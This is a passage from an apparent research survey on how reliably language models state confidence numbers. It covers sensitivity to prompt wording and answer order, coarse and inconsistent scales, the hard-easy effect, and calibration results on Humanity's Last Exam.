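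Xia and colleagues tested whether answers keep their relative confidence when the request changes. They altered either the request for an answer or the request for a confidence. The new confidence numbers had an average similarity to the originals of 0.986 after changes to the answer request and 0.913 after changes to the confidence request, where 1 is perfect. Adding verbal expressions of confidence disturbed the numbers more than new scales or small changes of vocabulary did. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

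These results suggest that the stated numbers reflect a real estimate and not just number habits, since largely the same answers get high confidence on different scales. But the comparison mixes answers to different questions, so a model could do well just by recognising easy questions, like the difficulty estimator in Xia and colleagues' simulation. The models were also rating their own answers, and no published test seems to show whether a judge ranks the answers within a group in the same order when the scale changes.

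Some recent models stated mean confidences below 25% when they tried to name the author of a text. This also supports the self-assessment explanation, because a fixed preference for 90 and 95 cannot explain such low numbers. Most likely, the model has some estimate of its chances, and habits tied to the format then determine which of a few familiar values it writes. It is unclear how fine this estimate is, because all these experiments measure it only through the stated number.

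### Too few values or inconsistent ones

A model can also lose information by using its scale inconsistently. If it maps "likely" to 70 on one occasion and 85 on another, two equally good answers can get different scores. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) separated this problem from coarseness with a test that involves no questions or answers.

The test is a round trip from numbers to words and back. The researchers drew a number between 0 and 100 and asked a model to describe that probability in a word or short phrase. In a separate request, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for the number it represented. If 72 became "likely" and "likely" became 75, the error was 3. Each of 19 models made 150 round trips.

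Some error is unavoidable if a model returns only a few numbers. If it returns *k* different values spread evenly over the scale, each value covers a stretch of 100/*k* points. The furthest point in that stretch is 50/*k* from the value, so the average distance is 25/*k*. A model that answers 50 every time returns one value, so its average error is 25. Petridis and colleagues treat anything above 25/*k* as inconsistency.

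| Model | Different values returned | Unavoidable error | Actual error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 23.9 |

GPT-5.4 did well with nine values, while GPT-OSS-20B used more than twice as many and had a larger error. Mistral-7B did worse than a constant answer of 50, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from a random pairing of its inputs and outputs. Using few values does little harm if they cover the whole scale and the model uses them consistently. In the film-review test, none of Qwen3-32B's eight confidences was in the lower half of the scale.

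The division between coarseness and inconsistency is only approximate. Real models don't space their values evenly, so their unavoidable error is higher than 25/*k*. An erratic model can also return many different values by accident, which raises *k* and lowers the calculated minimum. Both effects make the excess overstate the inconsistency. They are unlikely to explain an excess of 13 points, but they could account for much of the best models' excess of two or three points.

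Petridis and colleagues also found support for imitation in how models interpret individual expressions. When asked for the probability meant by each of eleven expressions, the models ranked them in the same order as people had in an older summary of 20 studies. "Possible" was the least stable expression for both models and people. But the models gave "possible" an average of about 51, compared with 37 for people. They were also more consistent about opposites. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

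Labelling the scale clearly did not always stop models from reading it backwards. The request explained that 0 meant an event would definitely not happen and 100 meant it definitely would, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. When GPT-5.4 nano also had to explain its number, it still reversed the scale in at least one trial and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Asking for an explanation did make most models' numbers more stable. However, a judge that reversed the scale would give its highest rewards to the answers it considered worst.

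## Does the number move when wording or answer order changes?

Besides setting a scale, whoever writes a judge's prompt has to word the request, decide how to present the answer, and sometimes order several answers in a list. None of these choices affects whether 360 has 24 positive divisors, so none should affect the judge's confidence in that answer.

Researchers have changed different parts of the prompt, and a result for one part doesn't carry over to the others.

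| Change | Example | What confidence should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer | "Answer briefly" instead of "Give only the answer" | Stay the same, if the answer does |
| Request for confidence | "How certain are you?" instead of "State the probability" | Stay the same |
| Wording of the answer | "360 has 24 divisors" instead of "24" | Stay the same |
| Order of the answers | 24 comes third in a list instead of first | Stay the same |
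| Meaning of the answer | "20" instead of "24" | Usually change |

The instruction to answer matters only when a model rates itself, because a judge doesn't answer the question, but the other changes all apply to a judge. The wording of the answer is a particular risk in training, since the policy chooses it. If a judge gives more confidence to one way of writing 24 than to another, the policy will learn to write it that way.

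The main experiments on rewording all had models rate their own answers, so their figures are only a rough guide to a judge.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models, using four sets of factual questions (SciQ, TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions). They defined three measures of how an estimate varies, none of which requires knowing the right answer.

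Robustness measures how steady a model's confidence stays when the instruction to answer changes. Each model answered each question under ten instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". For each question, the researchers kept only the instructions that led to the same answer as the first instruction and took the standard deviation of the confidences. They averaged these standard deviations over the questions and subtracted the result from 1. Because confidence runs from 0 to 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5.

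Stability measures how consistent the stated confidence is when the model words the same answer differently. The model answered ten times under one instruction, with some randomness, and GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. The calculation is the same as for robustness, but uses the confidences within the largest group.

Sensitivity covers the meaning of the answer. It compares the largest group, *L*, with the smallest, *S*:

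sensitivity = |*D*(*L*, *S*) − *D*(*L*, *L*)|

Here *D* is the average gap in confidence between answers from the two groups named. The second term subtracts the variation among answers that mean the same thing.

Suppose a model answers the divisor question four times. It writes 24 three times, with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85, and 20 once, with 0.75. The average gap in confidence is 0.167 between the two answers and 0.044 within the three 24s. Sensitivity is the difference, about 0.12. Stability is 0.95. If the model had stated 0.95 every time, stability would be 1 and sensitivity would be 0.

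The table gives averages over the four datasets for five of the ten methods, followed by a model that always states 0.95.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Token probability of "True" | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities of the answer's own text | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
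| Probe after the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Always 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Only the first method uses a number the model writes. The next two use token probabilities, and the probes are small classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity.

On individual datasets, stated confidence scored 0.98 or 0.99 for robustness and between 0.03 and 0.08 for sensitivity. The low sensitivity scores mean that stated confidence moved only a few points out of 100 when the answer's meaning changed.

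### Why a steady number can be uninformative

A model that always states 0.95 has perfect robustness and stability because its number never changes. High scores on these two measures are therefore a good sign only if sensitivity is also high, and sensitivity isn't high for stated confidence.

The probe that reads the model's state after the question is a real counterpart to the simulated estimator that used only question difficulty. It gives its number before any answer exists, so its sensitivity is exactly zero. Its average AUROC is still 0.70, compared with 0.63 for stated confidence. Recognising easy questions could therefore account for most of what AUROC measures on these datasets.

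Across all the models and methods, steadier confidence numbers tend to be less informative. Xia and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau was −0.80 between stability and sensitivity, −0.47 between robustness and sensitivity, and −0.33 between robustness and AUROC, so the more robust methods tended to be somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

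The formula gives zero when all ten answers to a question have the same meaning, so easy questions lower the average sensitivity for every method. They probably don't explain why stated confidence scored so low, because the token probability of "True" scored about four times as high on the same datasets.

GPT-4o's stated confidence was somewhat less robust than the average, at 0.96, and nearly twice as sensitive, at 0.11. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.70. Choosing among models by robustness alone would have penalized GPT-4o for its extra variation, although some of it was probably useful.

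The stated confidence of the two reasoning models, which had 8 and 14 billion parameters, separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of the other models, with an average AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.62. But it changed less when the answer changed, with a sensitivity of 0.03 compared with 0.07. Two small models from one family are too few to attribute this pattern to reasoning.

### Sensitivity to meaning is not sensitivity to correctness

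Sensitivity measures how far apart the confidences in two answers are, regardless of which is higher. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, the question asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. Llama 3.3 70B gave a confidence of 1.00 to the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 to each of the right answers, "Concave lens" and "Concave". Stability and sensitivity were both a perfect 1.00, yet a reward based on these numbers would have trained a policy to give the wrong answer.

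The comparison also uses only the largest and smallest groups. On a question about a chess tournament, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave 1.00 to three answers with different meanings and 0.00 to a fourth. Sensitivity was again 1.00 because the smallest group happened to be the one at zero, even though the other three answers had identical scores.

In a further analysis, the researchers separated pairs in which only one answer was right from pairs in which both were right or both were wrong. If confidence tracks correctness, the confidence gap should be larger in the first group.

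| Method | Gap, same correctness | Gap, different correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| Token probability of "True" | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| Probe after the question | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Stated confidence differed by almost the same amount between two wrong answers as between a right answer and a wrong one, so most of its small variation seems to come from something other than correctness. The token probability of "True" varied a good deal between two wrong answers, but it varied 50% more when one of the answers was right.

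These figures still don't show which answer had the higher number. A gap of 0.089 would be useful for ranking if the right answer nearly always had the higher number. In Kim and Kang's experiment, which did record this, the right answer had the higher number in only about a third of pairs, so there is little reason to expect it here.

### What the robustness figures measure

Xia and colleagues report average robustness scores of 0.986 for rewording the instruction to answer and 0.913 for rewording the request for confidence. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of 1.4 and 8.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

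The high first figure isn't surprising, because very little had changed by the time the model stated its number. The model answered under one of the ten instructions and then received the same request for confidence each time. The researchers also kept only the cases in which the answer had the same meaning.

That filter removed many of the cases in which wording mattered. The share of instructions that led to the same answer as the first was 88% on TriviaQA and 86% on SciQ, but only 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA. The filter is reasonable, because confidences in different answers cannot be meaningfully compared. But if no other instruction produces the first answer, only one confidence remains, its standard deviation is zero, and the question counts as perfectly robust.

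The average also hides very different patterns. When asked which electrode is the site of oxidation, Qwen2.5 14B stated 0.95 under all ten instructions. When asked to name the element with the symbol Ti, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer each time but stated 1.00 under five instructions and 0.00 under the other five, for a robustness of 0.50, the lowest possible. An average standard deviation of 1.4 points could mean that every number moves slightly, or that about 3% of questions swing between 0 and 100 in this way while the rest never move. The second pattern would be worse for training, because a few good answers would get the lowest possible reward for no reason.

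The figure of 0.913 combines several changes. The seven requests asked for:

- a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10
- a "confidence" or a "certainty" instead of a probability
- one of thirteen phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", written out or chosen by letter.

The request for a "certainty" should have differed from the first request by a single word, but the published version also asks for a number between 0 and 10. If the researchers used that version, the study has only one test that changes a word and nothing else.

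The phrases can lower robustness even if a model's behaviour never changes. Suppose that for every question, a model answers 100% to all five requests for a number and "Very Good Chance" to both requests for a phrase. The researchers converted that phrase to 0.80, so the model's standard deviation is 0.09 and its robustness is 0.91, almost exactly the reported average. If the model chose "Almost Certain" instead, which counts as 0.95, its robustness would be 0.98.

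The 0.913 therefore can't show that a model has a real estimate and converts it from one scale to another, since a model with no estimate could score just as well. The correlations between requests are better evidence, because a constant number doesn't correlate with anything. The finding that new scales disturb the numbers less than phrases do is based on these correlations.

### Two wordings for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet

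*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), a study of how models use web search, also uses correlations to test the effect of wording, as a side check on its main results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 100 factual questions under two versions of a prompt. In one version they had to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and in the other they had to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

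| Model | Correlation, search off | Correlation, search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

These correlations are too high for the stated numbers to be mostly noise. They also show more than a robustness score would, because both models must have used a range of numbers and given low ones to many of the same questions. But with 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value between about 0.78 and 0.90, so the differences between the four figures are not meaningful.

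A correlation doesn't show whether one wording produces higher numbers overall. If the second wording had lowered every confidence by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1, but far fewer answers would pass a fixed threshold.

A high correlation between wordings also doesn't guarantee that the best answers stay in the same order. Suppose 90 strong answers each get a confidence number of either 90 or 100, at random and independently under each wording, while ten weak answers get 55 both times. The correlation is 0.86, as high as those Kale reports, although the order of the strong answers is random. All of the agreement comes from the weak answers getting lower numbers under both wordings. A policy that has already learned to avoid obvious mistakes would produce mostly strong answers.

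The models also gave the answer and the number together, and Kale doesn't state whether the answer stayed the same under the second wording. Some of the disagreement could come from changed answers, in which case the correlations understate how steady the number itself was.

### Error scores under several wordings

Zong and colleagues tested whether prompt wording affected GPT-4o mini's overall error scores by using four versions of one prompt on PopQA's 14,267 questions. The model was wrong about 62% of the time with every version, and its Brier score stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. The correlation between its stated confidence and its token probabilities stayed between 0.52 and 0.55.

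They then tried five versions on nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with up to ten options each. They asked each question ten times per version and took the median confidence. The table gives the lowest and highest ECE across the five versions for four of the subjects. The last column uses the token probability of the model's chosen letter instead of its stated number.

| Subject | Questions | Stated confidence | Probability of the letter |
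|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 0.122 to 0.139 | 0.136 to 0.151 |
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 0.204 to 0.226 | 0.194 to 0.212 |
| Law | 1,101 | 0.436 to 0.473 | 0.231 to 0.407 |
| History | 381 | 0.279 to 0.352 | 0.314 to 0.454 |

In eight of the nine subjects, the ECE of stated confidence varied by less than 0.04 across the five versions. In history, one version had an ECE of 0.279 and the others about 0.35, while accuracy was between 56% and 59% with all five. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in history must have been about 87% with the unusual version and 91% or 92% with the rest. That small difference in confidence reduced the calibration error by a fifth.

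The probability of the answer letter changed more with the wording than stated confidence did, especially in law. This matches Xia and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is steadier than signals based on token probabilities. In law, however, stated confidence was worse calibrated than the letter's probability with every wording.

Overall scores have a more basic limit as a test of whether wording matters. Suppose a judge rates two answers to each of two questions, one right and one wrong.

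| Answer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right | 95 | 85 |
| Question 1, wrong | 85 | 95 |
| Question 2, right | 85 | 95 |
| Question 2, wrong | 95 | 85 |

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are the same under both wordings, because under each one, one right and one wrong answer get 95 and the others get 85. But the preferred answer changes on both questions. Steady overall scores, such as those for GPT-4o mini, don't rule out such changes. To detect them, a developer needs to compare the two numbers given to each answer.

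### Repeating the same request

A model's stated confidence can also change when the prompt stays the same, because models usually generate text with some randomness. A researcher has to know how much the number varies between identical requests before attributing a change to the wording.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate variation within one phrasing of a question from variation between phrasings, though for a model's answers and not for stated numbers. They rephrase a question several times, sample answers to each version, and represent each answer as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The total spread of the points is the sum of the average spread within one phrasing and the spread between the averages for different phrasings. They measure sensitivity to the prompt as the spread between phrasings divided by the total spread.

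The same calculation works for confidence numbers. Suppose a judge rates one answer three times with each of two wordings. It states 85, 90 and 95 with the first, and 75, 80 and 85 with the second. The variance within each wording is 16.7. The two averages are 90 and 80, so the variance between wordings is 25. Wording then accounts for 25 of the total variance of 41.7, or 60%.

Kale's correlations would be easier to interpret with such a baseline. If repeating the same prompt also gave a correlation of about 0.85, rewording would have had no effect, whereas a correlation of 0.99 would mean that rewording accounted for nearly all of the disagreement.

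### Small models and missing numbers

Small open models, which are cheap to run as judges, also have a problem with wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions, using five versions of each prompt. After each answer, a follow-up message asked for the model's confidence, in one version as a decimal between 0 and 1 and in the other as a percentage.

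The choice of follow-up didn't affect the main conclusion. With both versions, all five of the models studied most closely stated confidences far above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The excess changed by less than 10 points for four models and by more for the fifth. Changes in wording therefore probably wouldn't overturn a finding that small models are overconfident on hard questions, but they can change the exact size of the excess.

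Some combinations of model and prompt produced almost no readable confidence numbers. With the plainest version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 1 of 500 film reviews in SST-2, 3 of 500 news items, and 23 of 500 sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. With three other versions, the share of readable replies ranged from 29% to 100% and was at least 80% in 12 of the 15 combinations of prompt and dataset.

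All these cases used the same request for confidence and differed only in the wording of the earlier question, which the model had already answered. The eight-token limit on the reply probably contributed, because it leaves room for a number but not for a sentence introducing one. If the first prompt gets the model to write in full sentences, the program may cut off the reply before the number appears.

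If a training script gives a reply like this a reward of 0, a correct answer may get the worst score in its group because of the judge's phrasing. If the script fills in a default, it creates false data like that which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* at first reported for GPT-oss-120B. Skipping the answer is safer, but it biases the sample if the judge writes sentences more often for some kinds of answer than for others. For this reason, Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the share of readable replies for each combination of model, dataset and prompt. Averaged over prompts, Mistral-7B's share would have looked moderate, at 60% to 70%.

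Errors in reading the answer from a reply can also make a correct answer look wrong, which distorts every measure of calibration. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the five models averaged 80% accuracy with ordinary prompts but 14% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring program treated the first letter of each reply as the answer, and that letter was often the T of "The". Accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers searched the same replies for a stated answer, and was 81% when they had each model add a final answer letter after its reasoning. If ECE changes suddenly after a change of wording, it is therefore worth reading some of the replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

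### Example numbers, payoffs and principles

Requests for confidence often include a sample number to show the format. This number might pull a model's answer towards it, just as an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand pulls people's estimates. Karmakar and Chatterjee's decimal request gives 0.8 as an example, while their percentage request gives 75%. The two requests also differ in scale and grammar, so any of these differences could have caused the shifts in the models' overconfidence.

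The prompts in Zong and colleagues' study also contain sample confidence numbers. The PopQA prompt asks for four decimal places and gives 0.8765 as an example, and a worked example in the MMLU-Pro prompt ends with a confidence of 0.9500. A model that copied these numbers would look very steady across rewordings that kept them. To test for this, a researcher would have to change only the sample number, for instance from 0.8 to 0.3, and check whether the stated confidences change with it.

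Adding new content to a prompt can have clear effects. In their main experiment, Zong and colleagues told models they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 point for a wrong one, and earn 0.4 for "I don't know". They also added five principles, including one about treating all topics with respect and humility. A model that declined to answer still had to give a best guess with a confidence, so the researchers had a confidence number for every question.

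With these additions, the ECE of GPT-5 mini on PopQA fell from 0.172 to 0.104. The reported figures imply that about 54% of its answers were wrong without the additions and 55% with them, so the improvement must have come from the confidence numbers rather than better answers. Calibration also improved for all three models on SimpleQA-Verified, another set of factual questions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the principles, but it shows that a prompt can shift stated confidence without making the model more accurate.

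The new prompt means something different from the old one, so this isn't strictly a failure of robustness. But adding a sentence about humility to a judge's instructions could still change how many answers pass a fixed threshold. How an answer is presented also matters: Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence rose 18 points when the answer appeared as the model's own, about twice the standard deviation that Xia and colleagues found between different requests for confidence.

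The position of the number may also matter. In all four studies that collected stated confidence, the model gave its answer before the number. Language models write from left to right, so a number placed before the answer can't depend on the answer's final wording. A judge already has the answer in its prompt, but if it writes the score before its analysis, nothing it finds while checking the steps can affect that score.

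### The order of options and candidates

The judge in the divisor example is given one answer at a time, so there is no order to change. Order becomes a problem when a developer saves money by listing all four attempts in one prompt and asking for four confidence numbers.

Suppose the judge would normally give 95 and 90 to the two correct answers, 90 to the wrong answer 20, and 65 to the wrong answer 12, but adds 5 points to whichever answer comes first. If 20 comes first, it gets 95 and ties with the best correct answer. If the second correct answer comes first, both correct answers have 95 and 20 stays at 90. The policy would learn something different in each case, although the answers are the same.

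The usual measure of such effects is the flip rate, the share of comparisons whose result reverses when the order changes. A 5-point bonus for position can't reverse a gap of 30, but it decides every tie, and it erases a gap of 5 when the lower-scored answer gets it. Flips should therefore become rarer as the judge prefers one answer more strongly. Coarse numbers make flips more likely because many answers start tied or one step apart.

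In multiple-choice questions, stated confidence might also depend on the order of the options, since shuffling them gives the correct answer a new letter. The "instruction_reorder" version in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study only moves the instruction in front of the question and leaves the options in place. Xia and colleagues used questions without answer options, as did Kale. High robustness in these studies is therefore not evidence that confidence would stay the same if the options were reordered.

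Some indirect evidence comes from studies of token probabilities and accuracy, not of numbers that a model writes. When Karmakar and Chatterjee put three worked examples before a question, some of the next-token probability often went to letters from the examples. They calculated ECE from the probability of the chosen letter, both as it stood and as a share of the probability of all valid letters. The two results differed by an average of 0.247 with worked examples, compared with 0.085 when the instruction came first. The probability of a letter thus depends partly on what surrounds the question. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering such examples changed accuracy substantially, even for very large models.

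Flip rates from models rating their own answers would also be hard to apply to a model used as a judge. If shuffling the options makes a model choose a different one, its new confidence refers to a different answer, so the difference between the two numbers reflects both the new choice and any change in confidence. A cleaner test would keep the rated answer the same, move it through every position in the list, and compare the spread of confidences with the spread from repeating one order several times.

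## Is overconfidence worst on hard questions?

Models are most overconfident on hard questions. Their stated confidence falls as questions get harder, but their accuracy falls faster and can drop from almost 100% to almost nothing. Stated confidence should therefore change much more with difficulty than with the wording of a prompt, which usually moves it by a few points. On very easy questions, models can even be underconfident. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

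*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. That nine-point excess depends heavily on the mix of questions. The table gives averages over the 11 models for four of the sets, in which the models rated their own answers.

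| Question set | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT English (reading passages) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |

The format may explain some of the underconfidence. On every set in the table except BoolQ, a model had to divide 100% among the answer options, so any percentage it gave to the other options lowered the number for its own choice.

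The logic puzzles give the clearest comparison, because some models found them easy and others found the same puzzles hard. Four models solved 95% to 97% of them, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups and confidence by only 16. The set is small, though, because the researchers dropped every puzzle on which any model's reply was unreadable, leaving 86 of 230.

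A year earlier, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern for three models rating their own answers in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. GPT-4o got 79% of high-school chemistry questions right, 59% of college ones and 35% of expert ones. Its ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.311 and then 0.485. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its mean confidence fell only from about 92% to 84% while its accuracy fell by 44 points.

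Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without having it answer them. On expert chemistry, this cut GPT-4o's ECE to 0.161. The paper reports an average reduction of 58% for GPT-4o, but its table of averages appears to swap the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the individual results imply 43%. The method also made calibration worse on some easy subjects. A judge couldn't use it to compare answers, because the model gives its estimate before there are any answers to rate.

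### Setting the difficulty directly

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. In one question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions allow an error of 1, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true probability for each guess from official US life tables, so luck doesn't affect the score.

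With a margin of 1 year, the hardest version, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the easiest version, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points between the two versions, while the true probability rose by 82.

Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of each model's overconfidence against difficulty. The models' guesses were close to the best possible, so a slope of 1 means confidence hardly responded to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means it fell as fast as the true probability did. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with a mean confidence of about 80%. GPT-4o's slope was 0.604 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six.

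Some reasoning models may have answered by recalling the life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.177 on the 692 questions where its reasoning showed no such evidence. For o3, only 36 questions met this condition, and its slope on them was 0.412.

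LifeEval also makes difficulty unusually easy to notice, because the margin is given in the question. Confidence may respond even less to difficulty on questions without this cue.

### How a noisy signal produces the effect

Michael and colleagues give the same explanation that psychologists have given for this effect in people, which is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy for a model, which gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, with 30% right. The model classifies a question correctly as easy or hard only three times out of four.

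Of the questions that seem easy, three quarters are easy and one quarter are hard. The model's chance of being right on them is therefore

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

The same calculation gives 45% for the questions that seem hard. If the model states exactly these two numbers, it is perfectly calibrated.

But a researcher who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will find a strong hard-easy effect. The model states 75 on three quarters of the easy questions and 45 on the rest, for a mean of 67.5. On the hard questions, the mean is 52.5.

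| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Excess | Excess if every number is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 67.5% | −22.5 | −12.5 |
| Hard | 30% | 52.5% | +22.5 | +32.5 |
| All | 60% | 60% | 0 | +10 |

Adding 10 points to every confidence number reproduces the pattern in the real data: moderate overconfidence overall, much more on hard questions, and underconfidence on easy ones.

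A hard-easy effect therefore doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence is miscalibrated, since any imperfect estimate of difficulty will produce one. To test that, a researcher has to group the answers by stated confidence and check what fraction are right at each level.

### Models compared with people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, did this for five models and a large group of people recruited online. A program generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and both the models and the people rated their own answers.

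People got 66% of the questions right and had a mean confidence of 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and OpenAI's o1 was slightly more accurate. The models' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 20 points for o1 and up to 60 points for GPT-3.5. Mean confidence was very similar across the models, even though their accuracy varied.

People who were completely sure of an answer were right 81% of the time, so they were about as overconfident at the top of the scale as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But as their confidence fell, their accuracy fell more slowly than the models' did. People who stated 50% were right 54% of the time, so their accuracy fell by about half a point for each one-point drop in confidence. The equivalent fall was about 2.5 points for GPT-4o and o1, and about 1.5 for Llama 3.1.

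A model with a gradient of 2.5 might be right 85% of the time when it states 100 but only 60% of the time when it states 90. Its overconfidence doubles from 15 to 30 points as it becomes less sure. Random noise in the stated numbers can't explain this, because noise makes accuracy change less than confidence, as it did for people. The models seem instead to squeeze a wide range of real chances of being right into a narrow band near the top of the scale. Sun and colleagues class answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% as low-confidence.

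The gradient was steeper for GPT-4o and o1 than for the weaker models. Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger models show more of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate themselves. They also conclude that more knowledge is unlikely to eliminate overconfidence.

The measurement is useful, but the label is misleading for anyone choosing a judge, because GPT-4o and o1 were less overconfident overall than GPT-3.5. A steep gradient also makes a small drop in confidence very informative, so a developer could correct the numbers by stretching the scale. The claim may not hold for later models, since reasoning models responded to difficulty much better than the others on LifeEval. However, that test sorts questions by difficulty, not by stated confidence.

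People may also learn more than ChatGPT does from taking a test. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people predicted that they would answer 18.0 questions correctly, got 15.5 right, and afterwards estimated 16.7. ChatGPT predicted 22.7, got 16.3 right, and afterwards estimated 22.9, which was no more accurate than its prediction.

### Calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*

Overconfidence should be worst on very hard questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of academic subjects and found that the best models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration.

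According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the test's prompt asks the model for a final answer and an estimate of its confidence. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the answer with the correct one. The researchers calculate the published root-mean-square error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, and with the same bins the result can't be smaller than ECE.

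When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, models' calibration errors were above 80 points and their accuracy was below 10%. Most errors were still above 70 points in mid-2025, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results for named models as of May 2026. The last column of the table adds the calibration error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 90% confidence in every answer.

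| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 86 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 54 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 44 |

Errors in stated confidence have fallen a lot since Nova Pro, a model from around the time of the launch. But a model that always stated 90% would have improved about as much, just by getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than this constant 90%, while GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better.

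Calibration error also fell as accuracy rose across successive models from one company. In a February 2026 version of the entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 49. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 13 points higher and its calibration error was 11 points lower.

There are exceptions. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported clearly lower calibration errors for o3 and o4-mini than for earlier models (*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, 2025). On the leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate model had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, slightly worse than if it had stated 90% confidence on every question. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than this kind of error, so the runner-up's mean confidence was at most about 67%, and its lower error must come partly from lower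 confidence.

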